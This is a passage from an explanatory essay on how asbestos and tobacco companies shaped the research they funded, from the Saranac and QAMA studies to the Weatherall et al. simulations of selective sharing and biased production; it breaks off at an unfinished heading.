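The Quebec Asbestos Mining Association (QAMA) took a bigger risk than the cigarette companies by paying for a large study of the disputed hazard in its members' own workers. In November 1964, a month after Selikoff held an international conference on asbestos disease in New York, J. Corbett McDonald, an epidemiologist at McGill University in Montreal, wrote to Johns-Manville asking it to support such a study. QAMA received his proposal in 1965 and gave McGill a three-year grant.

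*McGill's dismissal of complaints alleging improprieties in its asbestos industry funded research* (Right On Canada, 2013), by David Egilman, Fernand Turcotte and Kathleen Ruff, includes several of the records that bear on QAMA's motives. Egilman, a physician at Brown University, has testified in lawsuits for both asbestos companies and injured workers. The paper quotes the minutes of a meeting that unanimously recommended McDonald's survey, and dates them to November 1966. Those present also thought that QAMA should control the research instead of working through universities or "letting it fall in the hands of the Government". They cited as a precedent the tobacco industry, which had started its own programme and "now knows where it stands".

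This remark shows that the mining executives saw the TIRC as a model and wanted control. People often treat it as proof that QAMA copied the cigarette makers' campaign of doubt. Taken literally, though, it means that the tobacco companies had learned something from their research, which is an odd claim because the programme had barely studied smoking.

A blunter record, from December 1965, gives QAMA's objective as the "desire to preserve the industry" and mentions its fear of bad publicity and hasty government action. Egilman and his co-authors also describe this record as QAMA minutes, but the writer reports what "Mr. Lindell assured me", so it reads more like an outsider's note of a conversation. Karl Lindell was chairman of Canadian Johns-Manville. He also chaired the Institute of Occupational and Environmental Health, which QAMA launched in 1966 to distribute its research money. The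 institute's other known board members were asbestos company executives.

By 1972 QAMA had spent more than $2 million on research, and McDonald's team had received the largest share, according to Tweedale and McCulloch's *Chrysophiles versus Chrysophobes* (2004). In the mid-1960s Canada shipped more than $160 million worth of chrysotile a year, so the whole programme cost the industry a little over 1 per cent of one year's sales at that level.

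McDonald's team followed about 11,000 miners and mill workers for decades. They found extra deaths from lung cancer, an unwelcome result for the sponsor. But they concluded that exposures below a certain level had been "essentially innocuous" in terms of mortality, apart from a small risk of mesothelioma and dust disease of the lungs. That level was 300 million particles per cubic foot multiplied by years of work, which a man would reach after 30 years in air with 10 million particles per cubic foot. The industry used this conclusion to argue that people could use chrysotile safely if they controlled the dust.

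### Egilman's critique and McGill's inquiry

Egilman first complained to McGill in 2002. The next year, in *Exposing the "myth" of ABC, ‘anything But Chrysotile’*, Egilman, Fehnel and Bohme (2003) accused QAMA's researchers of spreading several myths about the harmlessness of Quebec chrysotile. Part of the complaint concerned the dust measurements. The mines had used the midget impinger, which counted particles of every kind, and two members of the McGill group had reported in 1974 that its readings were a very poor guide to the number of asbestos fibres. Such errors usually make a hazard look weaker than it is, because they mix heavily and lightly exposed men together.

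Egilman also accused the team of manipulating data in a 1998 paper on lung cancer. Their analysis had produced some negative coefficients, which implied that asbestos protected the miners. They merged neighbouring dust categories until these disappeared, and if only the lowest category was still negative, they set its effect to zero. They described all this in an appendix and conceded "a degree of arbitrariness". Egilman says they deleted inconvenient data to make asbestos look innocuous, but the raw results made it look protective, so the merging did not hide evidence of harm. His better point is that such an absurd result should have made the team distrust the exposure figures altogether.

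A third complaint was that evidence was missing. The team blamed most of the miners' mesotheliomas on tremolite, an amphibole that contaminates some chrysotile, and said that a central group of mines had more of it than outlying ones. They never published which mines belonged to each group. In several papers, they credited the comparison to a study by a colleague, Patrick Sébastien, who told Egilman's staff that he had not made the comparison. In a CBC News report, *McGill asbestos study flawed, epidemiologist says*, Shochat and Loiero (2012) named two other specialists who wanted to see the data.

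The CBC's coverage in February 2012 led McGill University to review McDonald's work. The dean of medicine, David Eidelman, wrote to staff and students that month that holding a minority scientific view is not misconduct. After a preliminary review found no misconduct, he passed the matter to the university's research integrity officer, Abraham Fuks, who reported that autumn and saw no need for a further investigation. According to McGill's *Report finds no evidence of research misconduct* (2012), Fuks found that McDonald had properly acknowledged the industry's money and that there was no evidence that the sponsors had influenced his analyses or conclusions.

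The researchers had answered some of the criticisms themselves. McDonald conceded that the impinger was "not wholly satisfactory" but said it allowed a reasonably standard comparison across the companies. Fuks added that nobody could remeasure old exposures with a newer instrument. McDonald had told the journal *Science* that he left out the names of mines to protect their owners, and McGill argued in 2004 that the tremolite data could exist even if they were not in Sébastien's paper. Fuks could not identify the mines either, but did not think this made the analysis unsound.

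Both McDonald's critics and Fuks leave something out when they discuss his funding. At the 1972 OSHA hearings, McDonald called himself an independent researcher with no association with any asbestos producer. His critics quote this as a denial that he had company money, but he immediately went on to list his grant sources, including the Institute of Occupational and Environmental Health. He did not explain that the institute belonged to the mining companies. When the journalist Paul Brodeur pressed him, he called the relationship "very indirect". Fuks said there was no evidence that McDonald had consulted for the industry, but Right On Canada reports that McDonald had testified for asbestos companies at least seven times by 1986.

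Even if Fuks was right that the sponsors never interfered with the analysis, they had already chosen which workers to study. That choice did more to produce a reassuring answer than any misconduct Fuks was looking for. McDonald later reported that lung cancer risk rose about 50 times as steeply with dust exposure among South Carolina textile workers, who used Quebec chrysotile, as among the Quebec miners. A study of textile workers in the 1960s might have given the industry a much worse answer. However, QAMA could not have known the size of this difference in 1965, and it was natural for a mining association to study miners.

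### Tobacco research money today

The 1998 settlement that closed the Council for Tobacco Research also barred the companies that signed it from creating a similar body. Philip Morris International (PMI), which sells Marlboro outside the United States, was not a party to the original litigation. In 2017, after launching IQOS, a device that heats tobacco instead of burning it, PMI set up the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World and planned to give it almost $1 billion over twelve years. Researchers at the University of Bath and the campaign group Corporate Accountability later found that some of the foundation's grantees, including journal editors and peer reviewers, had not disclosed their links to it.

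PMI and the foundation ended their funding agreement in 2023, with a final payment of $122.5 million. In 2024 the foundation renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking and said it would take no more money from the tobacco industry. The organisation is now more independent because PMI can't threaten to withhold next year's grant, but it still started under its new name with PMI's money.

Companies also pay directly for much of the research on newer products. Tobacco Tactics' *Influencing Science Case Studies* cites a 2022 Cochrane review which found that tobacco companies had funded every randomised trial of heated tobacco that it covered. The Bath group, which runs the Tobacco Tactics site, reviewed a wider set of 40 clinical trials the same year and found that 29 had industry ties. It judged the trials too weak to show whether heated tobacco benefits public health. These findings don't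 prove that the trials' results are wrong, and a company ought to pay for tests of its own product. But with so few independent trials, nobody can say whether the sponsored ones favour the companies.

### What an outsider can check

The CTR published lists of its grants, so anyone could compare them with the promise to study all phases of tobacco use and health. A useful test of each project is whether any result could have counted against the product. The McGill study could have produced such a result, but most of the TIRC's grants could not, which is a reason to take QAMA's programme more seriously as science, whatever its motives.

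It is harder to find out who chose the scientists than who funded them. McDonald's papers often acknowledged QAMA's institute by its full name, but readers would have needed the list of directors to learn that asbestos executives ran it. Companies may also try to influence panels that they don't pay for. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence* (Tan, Kyriss and Glantz, 2013) describes how Philip Morris responded when the US Institute of Medicine appointed a committee on reduced-harm tobacco products in 1999. A company manager drew up a list of additional or alternative members, all with links to the industry. Tan and colleagues could not show that the company's wider effort changed the committee's report.

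Control over renewal matters most when the research is slow. Three years is a short grant for studying diseases that take decades to appear, and a team that depends on the next grant has reason to keep the sponsor happy. Outsiders can ask how long the money is guaranteed, who votes on renewal, and whether the sponsor has ever dropped a scientist after an unfavorable result, as the drug companies dropped Winkle. They will seldom learn which proposals a funder rejected, because grant lists include only approved projects.

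## Keeping unwelcome results out of print

A sponsor that chooses its scientists and questions carefully can still get a result it dislikes. If its contract gives it ownership of the findings, it can keep them from everyone else. American asbestos companies had such a contract with the Saranac Laboratory, which specialised in tuberculosis and dust diseases.

### The Saranac agreement

On 20 November 1936, Vandiver Brown of Johns-Manville sent the laboratory's director, Leroy Gardner, the terms on which a group of companies would pay for experiments with asbestos dust. The companies would own the results and decide whether, and in what form, to make them public. Gardner would have to submit any manuscript for their approval first. Legal Newsline's *Ill. court reverses $17.8M asbestos verdict* puts the number of funders at nine. In *Dukes v. Pneumo Abex*, an Illinois lawsuit, the plaintiff's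 expert Barry Castleman testified that the companies controlled the study itself as well as its publication.

Gardner was the leading American authority on animal research into dust diseases. He sent the sponsors quarterly reports, so they learned of his findings long before other scientists could. He was still able to publish some work under the agreement, including a 1942 article on how animal tissue reacts to chrysotile. His successor, Arthur Vorwald, cited the article in a draft of *Experimental Studies of Asbestosis*.

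### Eleven mice

Gardner was studying asbestosis and had not designed his experiments to look for cancer. In February 1943 he reported to Johns-Manville that 81.8 per cent of a group of mice that had breathed long-fibre chrysotile had developed tumours. Nine of the 11 mice in the group had tumours. In *Chronology of Asbestos Cancer Discoveries*, Schepers (1995) printed Gardner's notes on each animal, which can be grouped roughly as follows.

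| What Gardner recorded | Mice |
|---|---|
| Lung cancer that had spread to the liver and spleen | 1 |
| Lung tumour with many masses in the abdomen, type not given | 1 |
| Growths whose nature he was unsure of | 3 |
| Adenomas (benign tumours) or similar nodules | 4 |
| No tumour | 2 |

Gardner calculated that tumours were six times as common in these mice as in others at the laboratory that had not breathed chrysotile. That implies a usual rate of about 14 per cent. At that rate, 9 or more of 11 mice would develop tumours by chance less than once in a million tries, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The comparison was weaker because the other mice came from different experiments and might have differed in age or breeding. Gardner's numbers for the 11 mice also run up to 19, which suggests that the group had once been larger. If the missing mice had died young, the survivors would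 have been the ones that lived long enough to develop tumours even without chrysotile.

Gardner acknowledged the weakness in his covering letter to Brown, writing that the animals' susceptibility to cancer now seemed more significant than he had imagined. He recommended leaving the cancer results out of the report while he repeated the experiment, which would take two or three years. He wanted to use mice that rarely developed cancer, with an unexposed group for comparison. The National Cancer Institute rejected his application for funding, and he died in the autumn of 1946 before starting the experiment.

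### The sponsors' edits

Gardner left an unfinished monograph on asbestos. According to Schepers, the laboratory sent it to Kenneth Lynch, a South Carolina pathologist who had published one of the first American reports of lung cancer with asbestosis, and Lynch recommended publishing it unchanged. But accounts based on court records say that the sponsors agreed early in 1947 that any publication would omit "objectionable material", which meant any relation between asbestos and cancer.

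Vorwald's report on the experiments was ready on 30 September 1948, and Brown circulated it to the sponsors with his comments. Keasbey & Mattison (1948), a Pennsylvania asbestos manufacturer, replied that the report was confidential and belonged to the companies that had paid for it. It called the tumour experiments inconclusive and wanted the paragraph headed "Neoplasm" (tumour) removed. It also wanted human asbestosis left for a separate, later report.

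Brown had invited the sponsors to lunch in the Johns-Manville boardroom on 11 November. Most of the nine companies met and voted to delete the references to cancer and tumours, according to Legal Newsline. Brown also asked for the drafts back, saying it would be unwise to leave copies outstanding if the final report would differ substantially.

Vorwald and two colleagues published the experiments in 1951. Schepers says their paper repeated Gardner's descriptions of the lungs almost word for word but omitted the cancers in the mice. At 43 pages, it would have looked thorough to any doctor who read it.

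Courts have disagreed with plaintiffs about what the deletion proves. Legal Newsline's *Illinois appellate court reverses asbestos verdict* reported that in 2011 the court linked the companies' decision to what Gardner had told them. The law firm Hinshaw's *Civil Conspiracy Claims Still a Hard-Sell Under Illinois Law* describes another ruling for the defendants, in which the court accepted that the sponsors had voted unanimously for the deletion because the results were inconclusive. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court noted that it had rejected nearly identical conspiracy claims against two other asbestos companies twenty years earlier. But the legal question in these cases was whether the companies had agreed among themselves to hide the hazards of asbestos, so a ruling for a company doesn't show that it didn't vote to delete the tumour findings.

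Gardner's letter gives the sponsors a reasonable excuse for leaving out the 11 mice in 1943. But he meant to omit them only until he had a better experiment, and the laboratory later ran one.

### The second experiment

In 1951 Vorwald began the study that Gardner had designed, using mice from a strain that rarely developed cancer. He exposed 179 of them to chrysotile dust at about the limit then recommended for workplaces and left 181 unexposed. After 14 months, about 17 of the exposed mice (9.5 per cent) and 10 of the others (5.5 per cent) had tumours, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

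The gap widened as the mice grew older. By the time they had all died, according to Schepers, the exposed mice had developed tumours at 5.7 times the rate of the others. Schepers, who had by then succeeded Vorwald as director, wanted to check what kinds of tumours they were. Vorwald had taken the slides and records with him to Wayne State University in Detroit. Schepers visited him there and urged him to publish, but Vorwald never did.

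If Schepers is right, this experiment is more damaging to the sponsors than the first, because it dealt with both of Gardner's worries. QAMA sponsored it, and Schepers says he and Vorwald reported the results to the association in 1952 and 1954. However, he gives only the final ratio, not the number of tumours behind it. He was also writing about forty years later, long after the laboratory had dismissed him.

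### Were the tumours malignant?

Schepers wrote his article to answer a 1993 letter to the same journal from Philip Enterline, an epidemiologist. According to Schepers, Enterline thought Gardner had seen only ordinary adenomas, which many mice develop without breathing dust. Enterline also argued that Gardner would not have sought money to extend the experiment if he had believed his findings.

Schepers was right to reject this last argument, since scientists often repeat experiments they believe in. But the notes he printed don't fully support his claim that most of the tumours were "truly malignant". Gardner clearly identified cancer in only one mouse, although the mouse with masses throughout its abdomen probably had cancer too. He put question marks against two of the growths and wrote that a third was at least different from the usual mouse adenoma. Nobody can settle the matter by re-examining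 the mouse slides, because they disappeared after Schepers first saw them in 1949.

Schepers also argued that it made little scientific difference whether chrysotile caused benign adenomas or cancers, but the distinction matters for predicting whether workers will die from the dust. In a later animal study, Reeves and colleagues wrote that other researchers' mouse experiments with chrysotile had accentuated the animals' natural tendency to develop adenomas. Enterline took a similar view of Gardner's mouse work. However, a National Academies review concluded that rats and mice develop both benign and malignant tumours after inhaling asbestos, so Gardner's suspicion was correct, although his 11 mice were poor evidence for it.

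Similar evidence was already in print. In 1941 two German researchers, Nordmann and Sorge, had reported lung cancers in mice that breathed asbestos dust. A medical editorial, *Asbestosis and Cancer of the Lung* (1949), gave the rate as 20 per cent of the surviving animals and noted that the cancers differed in type from those that mice get spontaneously. The American laboratory that the sponsors' own industry trusted most had confirmed the finding, and the sponsors withheld that confirmation.

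### Lawyers and the Lanza survey

The lawyers were involved in asbestos research before the Saranac agreement. Between 1929 and 1931 Anthony Lanza of the Metropolitan Life Insurance Company and his colleagues examined workers in asbestos plants and mines at the industry's request. They reported chest X-rays for 126 workers, 67 of whom had asbestosis. The survey stayed private until the US Public Health Service agreed to publish it in 1935.

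Lanza let Johns-Manville see the proofs, and Brown passed them to George Hobart, an outside lawyer for the company. Injured workers were already suing, and state legislators were considering making silicosis eligible for compensation. Hobart thought it would help the defence if an official report distinguished asbestosis from silicosis. The two lawyers wanted Lanza to restore a statement from an earlier draft that asbestosis seemed the milder disease. In December 1934 Brown wrote to Lanza that the company asked only that the report include the favourable findings and not make the unfavourable ones look worse than the facts warranted. The published report called asbestosis milder than silicosis.

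This change was smaller than the later one at Saranac, because Lanza still published the high rate of disease. But a government journal printed the lawyers' preferred wording. Science for the People's *Asbestos*, an article in an activist magazine, complained that publication there gave an industry-funded study the authority of the federal government. Historians who blame the companies for the slow spread of knowledge usually also blame the companies' insurers, as Lilienfeld (1991) does in *The silence* and Egilman, Bird and Lee (2014) do in *Dust diseases and the legacy of corporate manipulation of science and law*.

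### Turner & Newall and Richard Doll

Turner & Newall, Britain's largest asbestos company, had less control over the scientist who studied its workers. In 1953 Doll, already known for his work on smoking, began studying lung cancer at its textile factory in Rochdale. He traced 113 men who had worked for at least 20 years in the dusty parts of the factory and compared the number of deaths among them with the number expected at national death rates.

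| Cause of death | Observed | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 11 | 0.8 |
| Other respiratory diseases, and heart and circulatory diseases | 22 | 7.6 |
| All other causes | 6 | 7.0 |
| Total | 39 | 15.4 |

Dividing 11 by 0.8 gives a ratio of about 14. The ratio is imprecise because fewer than one death was expected, and Doll cautiously put the risk at around 10 times the normal one. He had no figures for smoking, but smoking could hardly have explained so large an excess even if every man had smoked, since most British men of that generation did.

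Turner & Newall tried to prevent publication. Doll worked for the government's Medical Research Council, so the company could refuse to cooperate but could not order him to stop, and he published the paper in 1955 under his name alone. Tweedale (2007), in *The Rochdale Asbestos Cancer Studies and the Politics of Epidemiology*, credits him with fortitude, but also describes how he revised his drafts to suggest that the 1931 dust regulations had removed the danger. Some historians suspect that he did this to satisfy the company. He may equally have believed it, because the men with lung cancer had all worked in the dustier conditions before the regulations took effect.

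Turner & Newall later invited Doll back, and in the 1970s he and a younger colleague, Julian Peto, agreed not to publish without the company's approval. They found more lung cancers than expected among people who had started work after 1933, which showed that the regulations had not removed the danger. Peto presented early results in America in 1976, and a newspaper reported them. Doll apologised to the company and assured it that nobody would use its data publicly without permission.

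When Peto sent his next draft, the managers decided that refusing approval would do more harm than good and asked for changes instead. They wanted him to delete a passage on how chrysotile travels to the lining of the lung, where mesothelioma usually starts, or at least present the idea as speculation. Peto seems to have refused, and he also kept his estimates of past dust levels, but he accepted some of the company's other suggestions. *The Lancet* published the paper in 1978. The company had not hidden the main finding, but the paper's readers could not tell which sentences the managers had influenced. Peto later regretted having criticised the British safety limit for asbestos dust "far too obliquely".

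### The study of Quebec miners

Doll's paper worried the Quebec mining companies, although he had not studied miners. In the spring of 1956 the medical director of Johns-Manville and a Quebec clinic doctor suggested that QAMA commission a study from the Industrial Hygiene Foundation, an industry-supported body in Pittsburgh. *An Epidemiological Study of Lung Cancer in Asbestos Miners* (Braun and Walmer, 1957) reported the results to QAMA the following year.

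Their report includes some fair criticism of earlier work. Several doctors had counted lung cancers among dead asbestos workers whose bodies reached a pathologist, often because the case was unusual. A high proportion of cancers in such a group is a poor measure of the risk to a living worker. They also objected that Doll had followed only 113 men, none of them miners.

The Quebec study covered about 6,000 miners, but the way it selected them was a more serious flaw than the small size of Doll's group. It included only men who had at least five years' exposure and were in the industry in 1950, so it missed those who had already left. Braun and T. David Truan published the study in 1958 and concluded that the miners' death rate from lung cancer was not significantly higher than that of comparable people.

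Braun and Truan's report to QAMA suggested that miners with asbestosis were more likely to develop lung cancer, but the published article left this out, according to historians and lawyers who have compared the two versions. The finding was probably uncertain, since few of the men had both diseases. Braun and Truan could have published it with that warning, but readers saw only the comparison that favoured the sponsor.

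QAMA also knew more than the study contained. Schepers says that in 1949 he found records in the Saranac files of nine lung cancers and two mesotheliomas among Quebec asbestos workers. Ivan Sabourin, the association's lawyer, told Schepers that he had hand-delivered the material to Gardner. By 1958, Schepers says, the laboratory had more than 70 such cases, while Braun and Truan counted 19. Calculating a death rate from the 70 cases would require knowing how many retired miners there were. But a researcher who wanted to study retired men would have started with those cases, and Braun and Walmer thanked Sabourin in their foreword for his very great assistance.

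The 1957 report dismissed the cancers Nordmann and Sorge had reported in mice, partly because no other investigator had duplicated them. According to Schepers, QAMA, the report's sponsor, had received the results of its own mouse experiment about three years earlier, though the researchers may not have known about that experiment. Much later, researchers found 40 per cent more lung cancer deaths than expected among Quebec chrysotile miners between 1976 and 1988, according to *Cancer Mortality in Chinese Chrysotile Asbestos Miners*.

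### The South African survey

In South Africa a public research body withheld results from a survey of people living near the asbestos mines. Doll described part of the background in a 1975 lecture, *Pott and the prospects for prevention*. C. A. Sleggs, a doctor in Kimberley, had noticed that several patients with fluid around their lungs did not respond to tuberculosis drugs and that they all came from the same direction. His patients led to Wagner's 1960 paper on mesothelioma. The Pneumoconiosis Research Unit, where Wagner worked, then surveyed the mining districts of the northern Cape with some funding from asbestos companies. The historian Jock McCulloch, who examined the official papers, found that the survey had uncovered asbestos disease in people who had never worked in the industry. The companies objected, and the full results were not published. These findings most threatened the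 industry's usual promise to control dust inside its mills, because doing so would little help families living beside waste heaps.

### The tobacco companies' own laboratories

Cigarette makers could control their own employees' research without any special agreement. In the late 1960s, scientists at an R. J. Reynolds laboratory in Winston-Salem, nicknamed the Mouse House, studied what smoke did to animals' lungs. In 1970 the company closed the laboratory and dismissed all 26 researchers, after its lawyers had collected their notebooks. Philip Morris had complained to Reynolds that the work broke an informal understanding among the companies not to do such experiments in-house. Cost doesn't explain why the lawyers wanted the notebooks, although companies do close laboratories for financial reasons.

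A year later Philip Morris bought its own laboratory, the Institut für Biologische Forschung (INBIFO) in Cologne, through a Swiss subsidiary. Thomas Osdene, a senior scientist at the company, left a handwritten note about sending documents to Cologne and destroying important letters after he had acted on them. Ragnar Rylander, a Swedish professor, reviewed the research and passed on results. The company was paying him $150,000 a year by the 1980s, according to *There is No Scope for Tobacco Funded Research in our Society*.

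INBIFO, a laboratory in Cologne, compared the smoke that a smoker inhales with sidestream smoke, which drifts from the burning end of the cigarette and makes up most second-hand smoke. Rats that breathed sidestream smoke had more severe damage to the lining of their noses, and they still had breathing problems the next morning, when the other rats had recovered. The researchers estimated that similar reactions would require about three times as much of the smoke that smokers inhale. Philip Morris kept these results private, and a later animal study, *Sidestream cigarette smoke effects on cardiovascular responses in conscious rats*, calls the laboratory "secret".

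The rats breathed far more smoke than a smoker's spouse would, so the experiments couldn't show how many people second-hand smoke kills. But they bore directly on a question the company was disputing in public. Outside scientists could have repeated the tests sooner if they had known the results.

Philip Morris hired the psychologist Victor DeNoble in 1980 to study how nicotine affects the brain at its laboratory in Richmond, Virginia. He and his colleague Paul Mele found that rats would press a lever to inject themselves with nicotine, as they do for several addictive drugs. The journal *Psychopharmacology* accepted their paper in 1983, but the company made them withdraw it. In April 1984, it closed their laboratory. DeNoble told Congress in 1994 that managers had worried about how the research would look in lawsuits.

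Philip Morris had let DeNoble publish other work on nicotine, and by 1981 outside scientists had shown that monkeys would also work for nicotine injections. But self-injection was much easier for other laboratories to study in rats than in monkeys. Two Canadian researchers published convincing evidence in 1989 that rats would inject themselves with nicotine, six years after the company withdrew DeNoble's paper.

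### What outsiders could have seen

In 1951 nobody outside the Saranac arrangement could have known that Vorwald's paper left out tumours. The contract, the lawyers' comments and the deleted paragraph were in private files. Lanza's readers could not see Brown's letter either. Comparing a draft with the published version is the best way to detect this kind of interference, but outsiders usually got the drafts only through lawsuits. Even Turner & Newall's failed attempt to stop Doll stayed out of public view for about 30 years, and Doll never mentioned it when he gave evidence for asbestos companies.

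Delayed publication left more traces. Owens-Illinois, a glass company, paid Saranac to test Kaylo, its asbestos insulation. According to an opinion published by the Illinois Courts, Vorwald told the company in 1948 that Kaylo could cause asbestosis. Schepers and two colleagues published the animal experiments in 1955, four years after the exposures ended. An attentive reader could have noticed that gap but not the 1948 warning. Slow publication is common in science, so a gap like this is weak evidence of deliberate delay unless the researchers had already written up their results.

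Laboratory closures were the most visible of these events, at least locally. The 26 people who lost their jobs at Reynolds knew what they had been working on. So did DeNoble, but he had signed a confidentiality agreement and could not speak freely until 1994, when Philip Morris released him from it at the request of a congressional committee. A reporter in 1984 could have learned that DeNoble's laboratory had closed, but not why.

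The ownership clause was also hidden, but outsiders could have asked about it without seeing it. A journal editor in 1951 could have asked Vorwald whether his sponsors had the right to approve the manuscript and whether they had removed anything. Vorwald might have lied, but if he had told the truth, the editor could have asked for the missing paragraph before printing the paper.

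## Why a selection of true results can mislead

The paragraph missing from Vorwald's paper contained a result that the sponsors had hidden. A company can also mislead people with accurate, published studies by choosing which ones to pass on. In 1954 the TIRC sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet, *A Scientific Perspective on the Cigarette Controversy*, which emphasised the research that suited the tobacco companies and questioned the rest.

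In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) used computer simulations to study how far a selection of true results can mislead people who reason well. They distinguished two strategies. In selective sharing, a company publicises only the favourable results from independent scientists' studies. In biased production, it runs its own studies and releases only the favourable ones, much as the Saranac sponsors did.

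### How the model works

A group of scientists compares two actions. Action A is familiar, and everyone knows it works 50 per cent of the time. Action B is newer and in fact slightly better, but the scientists know only that its success rate is either a little above 50 per cent or the same amount below. A and B could be an old treatment and a new one or, for cigarettes, carrying on as before and acting against smoking.

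Each scientist starts with a random credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) that B is better. In every round, those with a credence above 0.5 try B a fixed number of times. The others use A and learn nothing new from it. The scientists share their results either with two neighbours in a ring or with the whole group. Everyone then updates their credence using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. A run ends when all the scientists are more than 99 per cent sure that B is better, or when they all prefer A and so stop testing B.

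Policy makers do no experiments but listen to some or all of the scientists. They start out sceptical of B, with credences spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. The propagandist sees every scientist's results, can reach every policy maker, and wants them to prefer A. He never invents or alters a result, and he has no influence over the scientists.

Weatherall and colleagues ran each version 1,000 times and left out the runs, at most 10 per cent of the total, in which the scientists settled on the wrong answer. The results therefore show whether policy makers follow scientists who have reached the right answer.

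### Selective sharing with 20 scientists

In one of Weatherall and colleagues' main simulations, B works 55 per cent of the time and 20 scientists each try it 10 times a round. The arithmetic is short enough to check by hand.

A success is about 1.22 times (0.55/0.45) as likely if B's success rate is 55 per cent as it is if the rate is 45 per cent, and a failure is less likely by the same factor. Bayes' rule multiplies a person's odds that the rate is 55 per cent by this factor for each success and divides them by it for each failure. In logarithms, each success adds one unit of ln(0.55/0.45), about 0.2, and each failure subtracts one. The evidence in a study, measured in these units, is its successes minus its failures, so a study with six successes and four failures provides two units of evidence in favour of B.

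An average study has 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, so each scientist adds an average of one unit a round. But only about 50 per cent of studies have more successes than failures. Another 23 per cent are ties, and 26 per cent are misleading because they have more failures. With 20 scientists, the propagandist gets about five misleading studies a round. Each subtracts about three units, for an average total of 15.8.

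| Scientists consulted | Units from the scientists | Units from the propagandist | Net | Net if no study counts twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +5 | −15.8 | −10.8 | −6.9 |
| 10 | +10 | −15.8 | −5.8 | +2.1 |
| 16 | +16 | −15.8 | +0.2 | +12.8 |
| 20 | +20 | −15.8 | +4.2 | +20.0 |

A policy maker who consults 10 of the 20 scientists moves toward the false view. If she starts with a credence of 0.25 in B, the average for the group, her credence falls to about 0.09 after one average round and about 0.03 after a second. If she consults all 20, it rises to about 0.43 and then 0.64. In both cases, every study she hears about is genuine, and she applies Bayes' rule correctly to each one. These figures assume that all 20 scientists are testing B. If only half are, both sides' contributions shrink by half and the direction of the change stays the same.

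The last column matters because the main version of the model lets a policy maker count the same study twice, once when she hears it from the scientist and again when the propagandist repeats it. Weatherall and colleagues defend this as realistic, since repetition does make evidence more persuasive. They also ran the simulations without double counting and describe the results as qualitatively similar, with a weaker propagandist. In this example, though, removing double counting reverses the outcome for a policy maker who consults 10 scientists, because she then needs to hear only nine of the 20, instead of 16, to move toward the truth on average.

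The example contains two separate errors. The first is counting the same study twice, which a reader can avoid by checking whether two reports describe the same experiment. The second is treating the propagandist's studies as a fair sample of what the remaining scientists found, which a reader can't fix by reading each study carefully.

### What helps or hinders the propagandist

Selective sharing misleads less when the effect is larger. If B worked 70 per cent of the time, fewer than 5 per cent of the ten-trial studies would mislead. The results the propagandist shared would subtract only about 2.4 units a round, again measured as successes minus failures, while each scientist would add four, so consulting one scientist would be enough to outweigh the propagandist. Selective sharing works best on questions where honest studies often disagree, and Weatherall and colleagues expect medicine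 to supply many of these because human bodies vary so much.

Larger studies also help policy makers. With 100 trials in each study, the share of misleading studies falls from 26 to 13 per cent, but each one is about twice as convincing, so the propagandist still subtracts about 16 units. Each scientist adds 10 units instead of one, so a policy maker needs to hear only two scientists to outweigh the propagandist. With much larger studies, misleading results become so rare that the propagandist can do almost nothing.

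Adding scientists doesn't have the same benefit as adding trials if policy makers have time to hear only a fixed number of scientists. Going from 20 scientists to 40 would double the propagandist's supply of misleading studies, while a policy maker who consults 10 would still get 10 units. For the same reason, Weatherall and colleagues recommend that funders with a limited budget pay for a few large studies, or that scientists combine small ones before publishing. Suppose a field can fund 100 trials a round, which add up to 10 units however they are divided. Ten studies of 10 trials each give the propagandist about eight units to use against the field, and two studies of 50 give him about two.

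Each side influences policy makers again in every round, so the length of the scientific debate also matters. When the propagandist is winning, policy makers do better if the scientists agree quickly and end the debate, but more rounds help them when he is losing. In the simulations, scientists arranged in a ring took longer to agree than a group in which everyone talked to everyone. Policy makers did better with the ring when B worked 70 per cent of the time and each study had 20 trials, and better with the faster group when B worked 55 per cent of the time and each study had five trials.

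This complicates an earlier finding by the philosopher Kevin Zollman that scientists with fewer links to each other are often less likely to settle too soon on a wrong theory. A slow debate may help the scientists while harming people who are waiting for their conclusions.

### Biased production

In the second version of the model, the propagandist runs his own trials of B. He uses the same sound methods as the scientists but publishes only the studies in which B did badly. Having more scientists now always helps policy makers, because the propagandist no longer draws on the scientists' studies. A bigger budget helps the propagandist.

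Suppose he can fund 50 trials. If he published everything, the trials would add five units in favour of B on average, however he grouped them into studies. But once he can withhold studies, how much he can hide depends on the grouping.

| Studies | Trials in each | Share that mislead | Average effect of what he publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 45% | −22.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 41% | −7.1 |
| 5 | 10 | 26% | −4.0 |
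| 1 | 50 | 20% | −1.0 |

If the propagandist splits his 50 trials into 50 studies of one trial each, he publishes every failure of B and discards every success, so B appears never to work. If he runs all 50 as one study, he has to report the successes with the failures. Four times in five, B does at least as well as A and he has nothing to publish. Suppose policy makers also hear from ten scientists who run ten trials each, and whose evidence is worth 10 units a round in total. Of the four ways to divide the propagandist's trials, only the 50 single-trial studies outweigh this honest evidence.

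The first row is an extreme case, because nobody would take a study of one patient seriously. Weatherall and colleagues say that the propagandist should use the smallest studies he can get away with. In practice, how small they can be depends on what journals will print and regulators will accept.

Biased production is also expensive. The propagandist would have to run 20 ten-trial studies to subtract 15.8 units, as many as all the scientists in the earlier example ran combined. A selective sharer gets the same effect without running any studies, and avoids the risk that readers will dismiss the work because a company paid for it. Weatherall and colleagues conclude that selective sharing is often the better strategy when many scientists are working on a hard problem. Industrial selection can make it more effective by increasing the number of favourable results available to share.

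### Balanced reporting

Journalists can unintentionally produce a milder version of the same effect. From 1949 to 1987, the US Federal Communications Commission's Fairness Doctrine required broadcasters to present controversial public issues in a balanced way. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, whose book *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) inspired the model, argue that tobacco publicists used the doctrine to insist on airtime.

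Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who reports one study for each side every round and is the policy makers' only source. With the numbers in the worked example, a typical study in favour of B is slightly stronger than a typical one against it, so each pair supports B by about half a unit. Two studies picked at random would support B by two units on average, and all 20 together would support it by 20. In the simulations, the balanced journalist never turned policy makers against B when the scientists had accepted it, but often made them much slower to accept it themselves. He never did better than a journalist who picked studies at random.

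### Reading silence as bad news

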